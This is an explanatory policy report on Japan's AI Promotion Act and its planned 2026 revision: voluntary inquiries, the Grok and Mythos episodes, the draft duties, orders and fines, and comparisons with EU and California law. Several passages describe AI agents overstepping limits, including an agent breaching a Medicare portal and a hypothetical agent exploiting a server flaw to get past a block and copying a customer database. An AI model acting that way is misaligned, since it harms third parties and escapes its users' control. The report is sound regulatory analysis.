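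Requiring an explanation puts some pressure on companies that care about their reputation, but a company that ignores the rest of the code can presumably ignore this requirement too. In its white paper, the party said the Cabinet Office should go further when a service often produces infringing material. It wanted officials to actively ask the provider how it prevents lookalikes and what it trained the model on, and then use the Act to give guidance.

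### Grok and the wait for an answer

In January 2026, users of X were using Grok, the social network's AI tool, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images, and posting the results. On 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy and economic security, announced that the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp. to make immediate improvements. According to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026), she told reporters that X had not responded and that the government would quickly consider "all possible options, including legal measures" if things did not improve.

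The government had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the images. Bernama (2026), carrying a report from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, said officials might issue guidance based on the AI law if X did nothing. As with Sora 2, the government started with an informal request and kept use of the Act as a later option.

X's silence in mid-January covers only the first days of the inquiry, and the company could have replied later. In another case that year, the communications ministry demanded an explanation for gaps in X's annual report under the platform law, which makes failing to answer an offence. In that case, X confirmed the gaps by late July.

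X answered a demand backed by a penalty but, at least at first, did not answer a request without one. This fits the case for adding penalties to the AI law, although the two requests were very different. The ministry asked about items missing from a published document, while the Cabinet Office wanted X to admit that a prominent product was causing harm and say what it would change. A company might well hesitate over the Cabinet Office's request even if refusing it carried a fine.

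X reportedly had tens of millions of users in Japan, so it had far more to lose there than most foreign developers. But the platform law does not give officials a general right to ask how Grok's safeguards work, so Japan's powers over the social network were of limited use in dealing with X's AI.

### Access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from general release, at first giving access only to a limited group of companies and organisations, including several American banks. The model was unusually good at finding unknown weaknesses in software, which attackers could exploit and defenders could repair. Japanese banks had reason to want access too. Much of their business runs on old computer systems, and cybersecurity experts thought Mythos posed a serious challenge to such systems, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's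 Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

On 12 May representatives of MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corp. and Mizuho Bank met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was visiting Tokyo, to seek access to the Mythos AI model. The US side promised to consider the request favourably, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bessent met the Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, the same day. She later said he had told her of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*.

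Katayama also announced a working group on the danger that Mythos posed to the financial system. Okasaka (2026) wrote in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* that its 36 members would include the Bank of Japan and banks ranging from the three largest to internet-only ones. The group was to develop a shared understanding of the threat, with contributions from the US government. At that point, the Japanese authorities expected to receive Mythos but did not yet have it.

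Three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it had given about 150 more companies and organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. Katayama confirmed that the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions were among them, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported that the government wanted to use the model to strengthen its cyber defences.

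Of the three efforts, this one had the clearest result, and Article 16 seems to have played no part in it. Japan was asking to use a product, which is easier to grant than a request to change one or explain a failure. The US government also supported the request. But diplomacy may have mattered less than the sequence of meetings suggests, because Anthropic was already planning to extend access to banks in Britain and the rest of Europe, and Japan received access as part of a large international group. Japan might have been included without Bessent's help, perhaps later.

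A bank with access to Mythos can search its own systems for weaknesses, but access alone does not show the government the results of Anthropic's internal tests, or who else has tried to misuse the model and how. For that information, Japan still relied largely on what the company chose to share. The party's white paper therefore called for the government's cybersecurity office to collect and study the safety information that developers publish, such as their reports on new models and on attempted attacks.

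That arrangement works well when a developer is open. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published an account of a large spying operation it had detected and stopped, in which AI had carried out most of the attack by itself. Because Anthropic had made the case public, the party was able to cite it in arguing for stronger cyber defences.

### Pressure for compulsory answers

By the spring of 2026, some of the government's own advisers were complaining about Article 16. At the panel meeting on 9 April, Ikegai described it as a framework for voluntary information collection. He said that as AI became part of the country's basic infrastructure, the government needed to find ways to make its advice and requests more effective. Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the cloud company Sakura Internet, said the matter was urgent because AI could now find an unknown flaw in newly released device software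 and attack it within tens of minutes, too fast for human defenders.

Others on the panel were more cautious. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, wanted officials to make the most of the existing law, including by quickly using its investigative provisions against serious copyright abuses. Naganuma, a member who sent written comments, pointed out that companies were already improving their practices voluntarily and asked the government to avoid reporting rules that overlapped with those for ordinary cyberattacks.

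The party went further than the panel in its May white paper, asking the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for unscrupulous companies that ignored requests under Article 16. It was mainly concerned that in an emergency Japan would know less than the United States, Europe or China, whose laws gave their authorities wider powers to get information. It also revived an idea from the 2024 proposal, that developers of AI important to society might have to report on how they manage safety. Three of the five people behind that proposal, Ikegai, Okada and Keiji Tonomura, sat on the party's working group for the new paper.

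To give officials more support and expertise, the party also wanted to at least double the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy team and build up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on the model of its British counterpart, with salaries high enough to attract leading specialists. Without such people, the government might be unable to judge even a detailed answer from a developer.

The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan, the government's official strategy under the Act, on 23 December 2025, and officials were already revising it by April 2026. They released a draft in June with Claude Mythos and similar models in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The draft promised closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers against the misuse of AI.

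The draft promised that officials would carry out studies under Article 16 more flexibly and keep the Act under review as more powerful models made the risks harder to manage. That passage did not mention penalties. The draft also took up the party's idea of AI sovereignty, which held that Japan should avoid relying too much on particular countries or companies and that its most important systems should be able to keep running if a foreign supplier cut them off. Under the draft, AISI would evaluate powerful models for dangers to national security.

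Businesses had less than a week to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained about this in a submission to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) on 23 June. It asked the government to consult industry widely before changing the law and to check that any new rule did not discourage companies from acting on their own. It also opposed transparency rules that would force companies to reveal how they designed or trained their systems.

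The federation suggested that where Japan could not avoid using a foreign model, it could at least control where the model ran and protect the data during processing. These measures would reduce the risk of leaks but would not give the government any information about how the developer had tested the model.

The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July. That June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Neither a flexible study nor a new penalty for silence would have brought it to light. The Australian prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

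If the same thing had happened in Japan, the AI Promotion Act would not have required OpenAI to tell the government any sooner. Officials could have used Article 16 to ask questions, but only once they knew there was something to ask about. A power to demand answers would have the same limit. To close a three-month gap, a government needs a rule that makes developers report serious incidents without being asked.

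The working group's 18 November draft is the strongest official evidence that voluntary requests had failed in Japan itself. According to 日本時事新聞, the draft states that the state carried out an inquiry under Article 16 and that some companies did not cooperate. It does not name the inquiry or the companies, or explain whether the companies refused outright, answered only in part or failed to reply. There is no basis for assuming that OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

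The public record of the three episodes does not identify the inquiry either. In the Sora 2 and Grok cases, politicians or officials spoke of using the AI Promotion Act as a possible next step, and Japan pursued access to Mythos by other means. The draft may refer to a later stage of one of these cases or to an inquiry the government never announced. The officials who drafted it were also arguing for stronger powers, so they had a reason to mention every refusal they could. The companies faced no penalty under the Act, even though Article 7 says businesses must cooperate with government measures.

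## How the revision was drafted, October and November 2026

The government turned to the problem of uncooperative companies in October 2026, as part of a programme meant mainly to spread the use of AI. On 1 October Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told a council on growth strategy that using high-performance AI was indispensable to Japan's growth. She asked Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI strategy, and two colleagues to produce a picture of an economy run with trustworthy AI, principles for reforming the rules, and an action plan by the end of the year. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) gives this background.

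On 22 October Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara chaired the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform. 日本時事新聞 reported that a review of the AI Promotion Act was one of five points on the draft agenda. Kihara promised an interim summary of the council's work by the end of the year. The council did not expect to work out the details of stronger AI governance until after the New Year, but the government had the outline of a bill five weeks after the meeting.

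The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported the same day that the government was considering fines for companies that neglected to guard against cyberattacks and companies that defied inquiries or orders. The Korean news site iNews24 relayed the report. By 18 November the drafters had dropped the fine for neglect, which would have been a direct penalty.

At its meeting on 26 October, the government's expert panel on AI strategy received the membership and work plan of the group that would review the law. The group's official task was to address the danger that misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI could threaten people's lives or health. This was already a narrower concern than Japan's earlier complaints about anime clips and sexualised images.

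### The working group

The group has seven members. Joji Shishido, its chair, and Naoto Ikegai are law professors, and Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada are practising lawyers. The others are Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo; Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA; and Miho Naganuma, who represents the business federation Keidanren.

Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada helped write the 2024 proposal for binding rules. All three and Naganuma had sat on the bodies that prepared the 2025 law, according to the attendance list in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). Those bodies included a member from an association of consumer advisers, but the working group has no consumer representative.

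Shishido had told the study group in August 2024 that the choice was not simply between binding law and guidelines, and that a general "AI law" had its limits. He said people had not yet used AI enough to discover its problems, so legislators would probably regulate too much or too little. In his slides, he preferred to start from specific dangers and then divide responsibility among developers, providers and users, and the group he now chairs worked in much the same way.

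Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting on 28 October by saying that the discussion could no longer be only about whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The minutes give the members' opinions without names, so they do not show whether the three members who wrote the 2024 proposal again argued for compulsion. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) summarises these minutes and the papers for the second meeting.

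On the evening of 9 November, before the group had agreed on anything, Takaichi announced at an international conference on AI security, hosted by the French government, that Japan would go ahead with reviewing the AI Act and related rules. At the group's second meeting two days later, members heard from six AI companies, including OpenAI Japan and Anthropic Japan, and then discussed the secretariat's first proposal for the contents of the law. The proposal had four parts: a duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders with penalties for disobedience.

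### One cell out of four

The secretariat first limited what the law would cover. It divided AI systems into those above a certain level of performance and all others, and risks into "specified risks" and all others. It saw a strong need for binding law in only one of the four combinations.

| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| **AI above the performance line** | Binding law | Existing laws and guidelines |
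| **Other AI** | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

日本時事新聞 reported that the 18 November draft described the specified risks as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The drafters considered it inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, or to deal with all its risks in one law. They made an exception where existing law could not cope because a risk was unknown or the harm could be on an unprecedented scale.

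This fits the more cautious opinions from 28 October. One member wanted to leave out issues that privacy rules and industry-specific laws could handle, and warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law. Another argued that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them.

Because their scope is narrow, the new powers would probably not have helped Japan with Sora 2's copies of anime characters or Grok's sexualised images. Both fall under "other risks", however capable the model behind them, so officials would still have to rely on Article 16, other laws and requests. Claude Mythos, which is good at finding weaknesses in software, is much closer to what the drafters had in mind.

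For the other three combinations, the government is updating its voluntary guidance. Since August, a separate expert group has been revising the list of risks in the guidelines for AI businesses. *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the group had moved from a list to a draft classification by its third meeting on 26 October, and that the secretariat's papers for all three meetings were not public.

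### Providers, users and the companies in between

The secretariat wanted binding duties for those who provide AI as a service, because industry-specific laws did not cover these providers. It left the regulation of users mostly to existing law. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital already commits an offence, and doctors and banks that use AI must already follow the rules of their profession or industry. Guidelines could encourage users to manage AI better.

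In a May 2024 paper, the government's AI Strategy Team (AI戦略チーム) had divided the field differently. It considered new legislation for developers of high-risk AI and grouped providers with users, under existing industry laws. The change makes little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop models and also sell access to them. It could matter more to a developer that publishes its model's weights and leaves others to run the service.

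The revision could also affect models that nobody outside the developer uses yet. A member noted on 28 October that industry laws apply close to the point of use, so no rules governed the development of models or experiments with them. The secretariat said on 11 November that it would work out how to treat research, development and service. A week later, the draft addressed "AI service providers" and applied only where there was some use in Japan, which suggests that the law would not cover a model still inside an American laboratory. But Kyodo's account of the final outline, relayed by the Chinese news site Sina, says the law would cover companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, so the bill may still address development more directly.

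The 18 November draft covers a provider if its AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people use the service to a certain extent in Japan. A foreign service that meets both conditions should "naturally" be covered. The drafters reasoned that a Japanese law should apply only where serious harm could occur in Japan, and that use there would help a company recognise that it had legal duties. They were also considering an exemption for AI that carries little risk by design, such as AI that does only one specialised task.

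The drafters did not say how much use is enough for the law to apply. If they count users, as the platform and smartphone laws do, they could miss the models that worry them most. In June 2026, the only known recipients of Mythos in Japan were the government and a few financial institutions. A test based on what a model can do for its users, or on how important those users are, would avoid this problem, but companies would find it harder to apply to themselves.

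Many Japanese companies build their products on another company's model. The drafters thought it reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures. They were cautious about putting the same duties on a company that merely adds an already regulated AI to its own service, because doing so could discourage innovation. Such a company may also be unable to do much about safety. Yosuke Okada had told the expert panel on 26 October that companies using outside services could not verify how those services processed data internally.

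The reasoning depends on the original provider being covered. If a company builds on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the state may have no provider to turn to. On 28 October, a member raised the problem of open-weight models whose developers are unknown. None of the five items in the 18 November draft deals with it separately. The draft also didn't settle what happens when a company retrains someone else's model and weakens its safeguards, rather than using it unchanged.

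### When companies would have to answer

The members first discussed whether companies should have to disclose anything. One member thought that voluntary information gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require certain disclosures by law. The drafters adopted this view and cited the state's experience with companies that had not cooperated with an inquiry. They also accepted a main objection to compulsion, that much of the technology in an advanced model is a trade secret. The state would have the power to demand reports but would consider how to protect sensitive information when using it.

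Article 16 provides for the analysis of cases in which someone's rights or interests have already been infringed. A member asked whether officials could require a report earlier, when there was only a danger of infringement. There is a good case for allowing this, since a report made after a biological attack comes too late to help prevent it. But a danger is harder to define than an injury, so a company may not know when it has to report.

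The draft dealt with this by separating reports that officials demand from reports that companies must make unprompted. The drafters considered it essential for the state to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm had occurred or might occur, so officials could presumably demand a report in either case. The duty to report unprompted concerned the occurrence of serious harm. A company that found a dangerous weakness in its model before anyone exploited it might therefore have no duty to report it unless asked.

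### Direct penalties and emergency orders

On 28 October the members also raised the possibility of direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety was at stake. A direct penalty punishes a company for the conduct itself, such as releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, so the company has a reason to be careful before officials get involved.

On 18 November, the drafters chose indirect penalties, which would punish companies only for failing to respond to the state. They rejected direct penalties for what companies do, or fail to do, in developing and using AI. A company that neglected its safety duty would receive a recommendation and, if it ignored that, an order. One passage of the draft includes penalties for not following a recommendation, but the list of what the law should contain attaches them to orders and reporting duties.

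An indirect penalty makes the offence easier to define. There is no agreement yet on what counts as adequate safeguards for an advanced model, but an order can specify what a particular company must do and by when. However, a careless company risks nothing until officials notice the problem and tell it to act. An indirect penalty is therefore less suited to prevention than to dealing with malicious companies that refuse to talk, which was the government's main concern according to Kyodo, as relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home.

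Emergency orders would have let the state act without first issuing a recommendation. That could matter in an AI-driven attack, which might be over long before a company had answered a recommendation. But a hasty order, perhaps based on a mistaken report, could shut down a service that many businesses rely on. The 18 November draft includes recommendations and orders but does not mention an emergency order, so the members' question remained open at that stage.

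### Where to draw the performance line

The papers for the first meeting compared foreign laws that define advanced models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California and some other American states use 10²⁶, ten times as many. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, so it can easily tell whether the law will apply.

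A member objected that developers would need less computation in future to reach the same level of ability, and said the law also needed categories based on measured ability. If, for example, the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁴. That is below both thresholds, so the law would not apply to the new model even though it would be just as dangerous.

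Measuring a model's ability deals with this, since testers can check directly whether the model can help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. But someone has to design and run the tests, and a developer learns the result only once the model exists. The result also depends on the tools and time testers give the model.

The drafters emphasized whether AI could play a central part in serious harm, which is closer to a test of ability than of computation. They wanted clear criteria so that companies could predict whether they were covered, but they gave no figure or list of tests. Japan could use computation to decide which models to test and ability to decide which to regulate, but the draft does not commit the government to this or any other method.

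### The outline of 27 November and the wider reform

The secretariat had sent the 18 November draft to members in writing instead of calling a meeting. They met on 27 November, with Shiozaki present, and the government presented the outline of the bill the same day, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The outline kept the duties to take safety measures and to report serious incidents. According to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, it also provided for on-site inspections, which were not among the five items of the earlier draft, and set fines for disobeying orders.

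Also on 27 November, the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council started work on removing obstacles to AI. Its subjects include AI in licensed professions, self-driving cars and robotaxis, and it plans to report around May 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026). Another panel had met for the first time on 24 November to discuss which tasks the law should reserve for qualified people and who is responsible for a contract that an AI agent makes, such as an order over its owner's budget. 日本時事新聞 reported that this panel was to settle its basic approach by the end of the year.

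*Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use. Workplace use could still grow considerably. In a July 2025 survey of about 96,000 workers, which the Cabinet Office showed the expert panel, 46.8% of those in information and communications said their workplace had introduced or was trying out generative AI, compared with 12.4% in transport and logistics and 8.9% in health and social care.

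The 18 November draft stated that Japan had no need to change its policy of promoting AI. A hospital or haulage company that wants to use AI can expect fewer legal obstacles and, under the plan so far, no new duties from the revised Act. The new duties would fall on the few companies whose models such organisations might use.

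## What the November 2026 outline would require and punish

The revised Act would require companies within its scope to take safety measures and report serious incidents. If a company fell short, officials could question it, inspect its offices, recommend changes and then order them, and seek a penalty if it refused. Most of this procedure appears in the 18 November draft, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. The press reported more details when the government presented its outline on 27 November.

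The size of the penalties is the least certain part. Only Faisal's article, on a small technology site, gives figures: fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison. The 18 November draft gave no amounts, and neither did Jiji Press's English report on the outline, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, or the Chinese site Sina's relay of an account by the news agency Kyodo. The reported fine is plausible, because ¥100 million is also the highest fine for a company under Japan's personal information and platform laws. The government could still change the penalties.

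### Who would have to comply

According to Kyodo, the outline has much the same two conditions as the 18 November draft: the AI must be powerful enough to cause a serious accident, and it must have a certain number of users in Japan. People and businesses that only use AI would not face these penalties. Faisal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies the law would cover if enough people in Japan used their services.

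According to Faisal, the government would designate developers as "specified service providers" based on their number of users and the performance of their products. The earlier draft left open who would apply the criteria. Designation would let a company know when the law starts to apply to it. But a new developer could become popular in Japan within days, long before officials had finished assessing it. A law that applied automatically would cover that developer from the start, but the developer would have to judge for itself whether it met the criteria.

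Counting users is also harder for AI than for a social network. A bank might give thousands of employees access under a single contract with a developer. Another customer might run hundreds of agents around the clock on one account. Some people use a model through another company's app without knowing which developer made it. The bill will have to specify whether to count people, accounts or customers, or to measure how much work the AI does.

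### What the safety duty would involve

Jiji described the duty as taking measures to prevent cyberattacks. Kyodo's broader account gives two kinds of example. A company would have to make its AI refuse to answer questions that could assist terrorism, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It would also have to stop its AI from overstepping its limits, for example by breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it.

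Faisal reports that providers whose AI is capable of offensive cyber operations would have additional duties to verify their users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. Harmful requests are hard to identify because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. A hospital's security staff, for example, may need to know exactly how a piece of malicious software works. With verification, a provider could give a security team more help than an anonymous customer. This would not stop a criminal who had stolen a verified account, or one who split an attack into steps that each looked harmless.

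A refusal rule does little to prevent unintended break-ins, since the user may have asked for something innocent and the AI agent may try to get past a server's lock to finish the task. The developer has to limit which systems the agent can reach, monitor what it does, and perhaps make it ask a person before risky steps. These controls can make the agent slower and less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them light.

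The 18 November draft worded the duty as one to take measures for safety rather than to guarantee it. A developer with good safeguards would therefore not necessarily break the law if someone got round them. The difficult cases will involve safeguards that were reasonable when the developer released the model but have since become too weak. The accounts of the outline do not explain how officials would judge these cases, and Kyodo reported that the government would settle the detailed standards later.

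### Questions, tests and orders

Companies would have to report serious harm without being asked and answer officials' demands for information. According to Faisal, the most serious threats would be reported to the prime minister. The government needs this information partly to warn other potential victims and decide what to do itself.

The drafters also wanted a larger role for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which already evaluates the safety of AI models. Faisal reports that under the revised law, AISI would assess how capable an AI is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The capability test could help determine whether the law covers a company, and the safeguard test could lead to an order.

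A company loses little by letting AISI test its model when the result is only advice, but it would have more reason to dispute a result that could lead to an order. It would want to know what AISI asked the model to do, how many attempts it made and what tools it used. Publishing all of this in advance would let developers tune their models to pass, while keeping the tests secret would make it hard to check whether the judgement was fair. AISI could avoid both problems by publishing its methods and keeping the test questions secret.

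According to Faisal, officials could inspect a company's premises if they found its safety measures inadequate. They would learn most from inspecting the sites where its records and engineers are located, which for the American developers are mainly in the United States.

A recommendation would come next, followed by an order and finally a penalty, according to both Kyodo and Faisal. Faisal adds that the government could publicly name companies that did not comply with a recommendation or an order.

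An order that suspended a service could hurt Japanese customers too. On 11 November Kyodo reported that if the law covered American model developers, the government would also have to work out how to protect users in Japan.

### Which breach carries which penalty

The table combines the 18 November draft with the press reports on the outline.

| What the company does | Reported consequence |
|---|---|
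| Takes inadequate safety measures | No penalty at this stage; possible inspection and recommendation |
| Fails to report serious harm unprompted | Unclear; possibly a penalty |
| Refuses a demand for a report | Penalty, amount not reported |
| Makes a false report | Penalty, amount not reported |
| Ignores a recommendation | Possible publication of its name, then an order |
| Disobeys an order | Fine of up to ¥100 million; possible publication of its name |

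The draft is unclear about the case in the second row. Its list of contents includes penalties for breaking "reporting duties", a heading that covers both reports after serious harm and answers to official demands. On a broad reading, a company that failed to report serious harm would commit an offence even if officials had not yet asked about it. But the passage explaining the penalties refers only to companies that fail to do what officials have asked. On this narrower reading, a company could hide an incident without risking a penalty until officials learned of it and asked about it. That would defeat much of the purpose of a duty to report, so the government has good reason to choose the broader reading.

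The fine for refusing to answer could also be much smaller than ¥100 million. Under the personal information law, a company that ignores a demand for a report or lies in its answer risks a fine of only ¥500,000, about $3,000. If the AI bill copied this penalty, a developer would risk no more than that for keeping its test results secret.

Faisal writes that "individuals found in violation" could go to prison but does not specify the violation or the individuals. Japanese laws of this type usually punish both the person who committed the offence on the company's behalf and the company, which is fined. For example, the revised whistleblower law took effect on 1 December 2026. A person who dismisses or disciplines a worker for reporting wrongdoing now faces up to six months in prison or a fine of up to ¥300,000, and the company faces a fine of up to ¥30 million, according to 日本時事新聞's *改正公益通報者保護法、12月1日施行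 通報理由の解雇に刑事罰、法人は罰金3000万円以下* (2026).

If the AI bill followed the same pattern, the prison term would probably apply to whoever decided to disobey an order, such as an executive in San Francisco or a manager in Tokyo who had the authority to comply. An engineer who had only built a weak safeguard would not be at risk, and neither would a sales representative with no say over the model. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person was responsible, which is difficult when a large company makes decisions by committee.

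### A break-in, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a shop in Osaka uses an American developer's AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier's website blocks the agent. The agent exploits a flaw in the supplier's server and copies its whole customer database along with the prices. Neither the shop nor the developer intended this. The revised Act applies because the developer has enough users in Japan and its model is capable enough.

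The safety duty is meant to prevent break-ins like this one, but the break-in does not in itself make the developer punishable. Even if the developer had tested the agent badly, or had known that it sometimes forced its way into systems, officials would have to tell the developer to do something before it could be punished.

The developer now has to decide whether to report the incident. Copying one supplier's records may not count as serious harm, since the drafters were concerned with severe disruption to society. If the same agent had shut down a hospital or a power company, the case for reporting would be clear. A developer that stays silent about serious harm may already be committing an offence, depending on how the bill is worded.

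Officials might first hear about the break-in from the supplier, which may have to report the leak to the privacy regulator. The supplier can see that someone got in but may not know it was an AI agent. The police might trace the connection to the shop, and the shop's records might then lead to the developer. By then, weeks could have passed, and the agent might have broken into other companies.

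The officials then demand a report with the agent's logs, the developer's test results and a list of similar incidents. If the developer refuses to answer or lies, it can be punished, and this is the first step at which the 18 November draft clearly allows punishment. The developer might object that its tests are trade secrets. The drafters promised to handle such information carefully but did not mention a right to withhold it.

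If the developer answers honestly, AISI could build an imitation of the supplier's network and run the agent on it many times to see how often it breaks in. If it broke in on, say, 3 of 200 runs, officials would have to decide whether that was acceptable for a product that does thousands of tasks a day. They could inspect the developer's Tokyo office, but might find little there beyond sales contracts.

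The officials next recommend that the developer stop the agent from using security flaws it discovers and make it ask the customer before trying another way into a blocked site. The developer declines, arguing that the change would also stop security companies from using the agent for legitimate tests. The government can now publish the developer's name, but the developer still faces no fine. The officials then issue an order with a deadline. If the developer misses the deadline, it can be fined up to ¥100 million, and whoever decided to disobey may face prison.

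If it complies on the last day, it pays nothing to the state, even though several months have passed since the break-in. The supplier can sue for its losses under ordinary civil law. A criminal case over the break-in would be difficult, because Japan's law against unauthorised access is aimed at people who break in deliberately. The police could have prosecuted a customer who told the agent to hack the supplier, but no customer did, so there may be nobody to prosecute.

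### Comparison with the European Union and California

The European Union and California also regulate the most advanced models. For their laws, the table uses figures that 日本時事新聞 took from a Cabinet Office comparison. The last row shows how long a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty.

| | Japan, as reported | European Union's AI Act | California |
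|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Able to play a central part in serious harm, and used to a certain extent in Japan | General-purpose models, with "systemic risk" presumed from 10²⁵ operations | Foundation models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| What leads to a penalty | Refusing an official demand or order | Breaking the law's duties | Breaking the law's duties |
| Maximum penalty | ¥100 million, about $628,000 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil penalty of $1 million |
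| Time to earn it | 6.6 minutes | 11 days | 10.5 minutes |

The exact number of operations probably matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, since their best models are likely well above both thresholds. It matters more to smaller developers, including Japanese ones. For example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. In Japan, its status would depend on what it could do and how many people used it.

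The proposed Japanese fine is close in size to California's and far smaller than the European one. For the company in the table, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, nearly 2,400 times the Japanese fine. That maximum is for the worst cases, and regulators rarely impose it. But it rises with a company's revenue, whereas a fixed fine matters less as revenue grows.

Japan would be more lenient than California or the European Union about when a company becomes punishable. California requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer can be penalized for missing the deadline or failing to follow its own plan, even if no official has warned it. In the European Union, the Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties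 as well as for giving incorrect answers. If the agent in the hypothetical case had caused a disaster, Californian and EU authorities could have looked for a breach that had already happened, while Japanese officials would mostly have had to wait for the developer to defy them.

Japan's method makes it hard for a developer to break the law by accident, because the developer first receives a specific instruction and has time to comply. The drafters also wanted to align the rules with those abroad and avoid requiring duplicate reports, so a developer that already reports incidents in California might need to do little more than send Japan a copy.

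### What a fine of ¥100 million could achieve

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. That is about $190,000 a minute, so together they would take in the equivalent of the maximum fine, $628,000, in a little over three minutes. A company that considered only money would disobey any order that cost more than the fine to carry out. Many orders would, because changing an agent's safeguards can take a team of engineers several weeks and make the product less attractive.

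Even repeated fines would be small for these companies. If the government issued a new order every month and a developer disobeyed all twelve, the fines could reach ¥1.2 billion a year, or about $7.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn that in 40 minutes. A daily fine that grew until the company complied could be more effective, but the accounts of the outline do not mention one.

The stronger pressure would come from disobedience being a crime. Banks and ministries check their suppliers, and some may not want to sign a contract with a company convicted of defying the government over safety. A listed company may have to tell its investors about the case. Unlike a fine, the prison term cannot be passed on to the company, so even a small chance of prosecution could make a manager reluctant to sign a letter refusing an order. Each repeated offence would also make it harder for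 the company to present the dispute as a misunderstanding.

Publishing a company's name could work sooner, because the government could do it without going to court as soon as the company ignored a recommendation. The damage to the company would depend on why it had refused. Customers might abandon a developer that had left hospitals exposed to a known danger, but some might side with one that had refused to hand over private conversations. The government would therefore need to explain clearly what it had asked for, which would be awkward if the details would help attackers.

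These deterrents work best on a developer that sells to large Japanese organisations and wants a reputation for safety. A company with many casual users and few business customers has less to fear from a conviction or bad publicity. The fine itself might have to provide most of the deterrence for such a company, and ¥100 million is probably too little.

### What the government still has to decide

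The most important detail still missing from accounts of the November outline is the performance threshold. The government could write a figure into the Act, where only the Diet could change it, or leave it to a cabinet order that officials could update as models improve. A cabinet order suits a fast-moving technology better, but it would also let a later government extend the law to many more companies without the Diet's approval.

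The level of use in Japan, the definition of a serious incident and the deadline for reporting one are also undecided. A very short deadline would give officials early warning but incomplete facts, since a developer may need days to work out what its agent did. One solution would be to require a brief notice within a day or two, followed by a full report.

Protecting trade secrets will take more than a promise to be careful. Officials already have a duty to keep secrets, and Japan's freedom of information law lets ministries withhold business secrets from the public. But a full report on how someone got past a model's safeguards could also serve as instructions for doing it again, and a government file of such reports from several developers would be an obvious target for hackers. The bill could limit who sees the material, or let officials examine the most dangerous parts without taking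 a copy.

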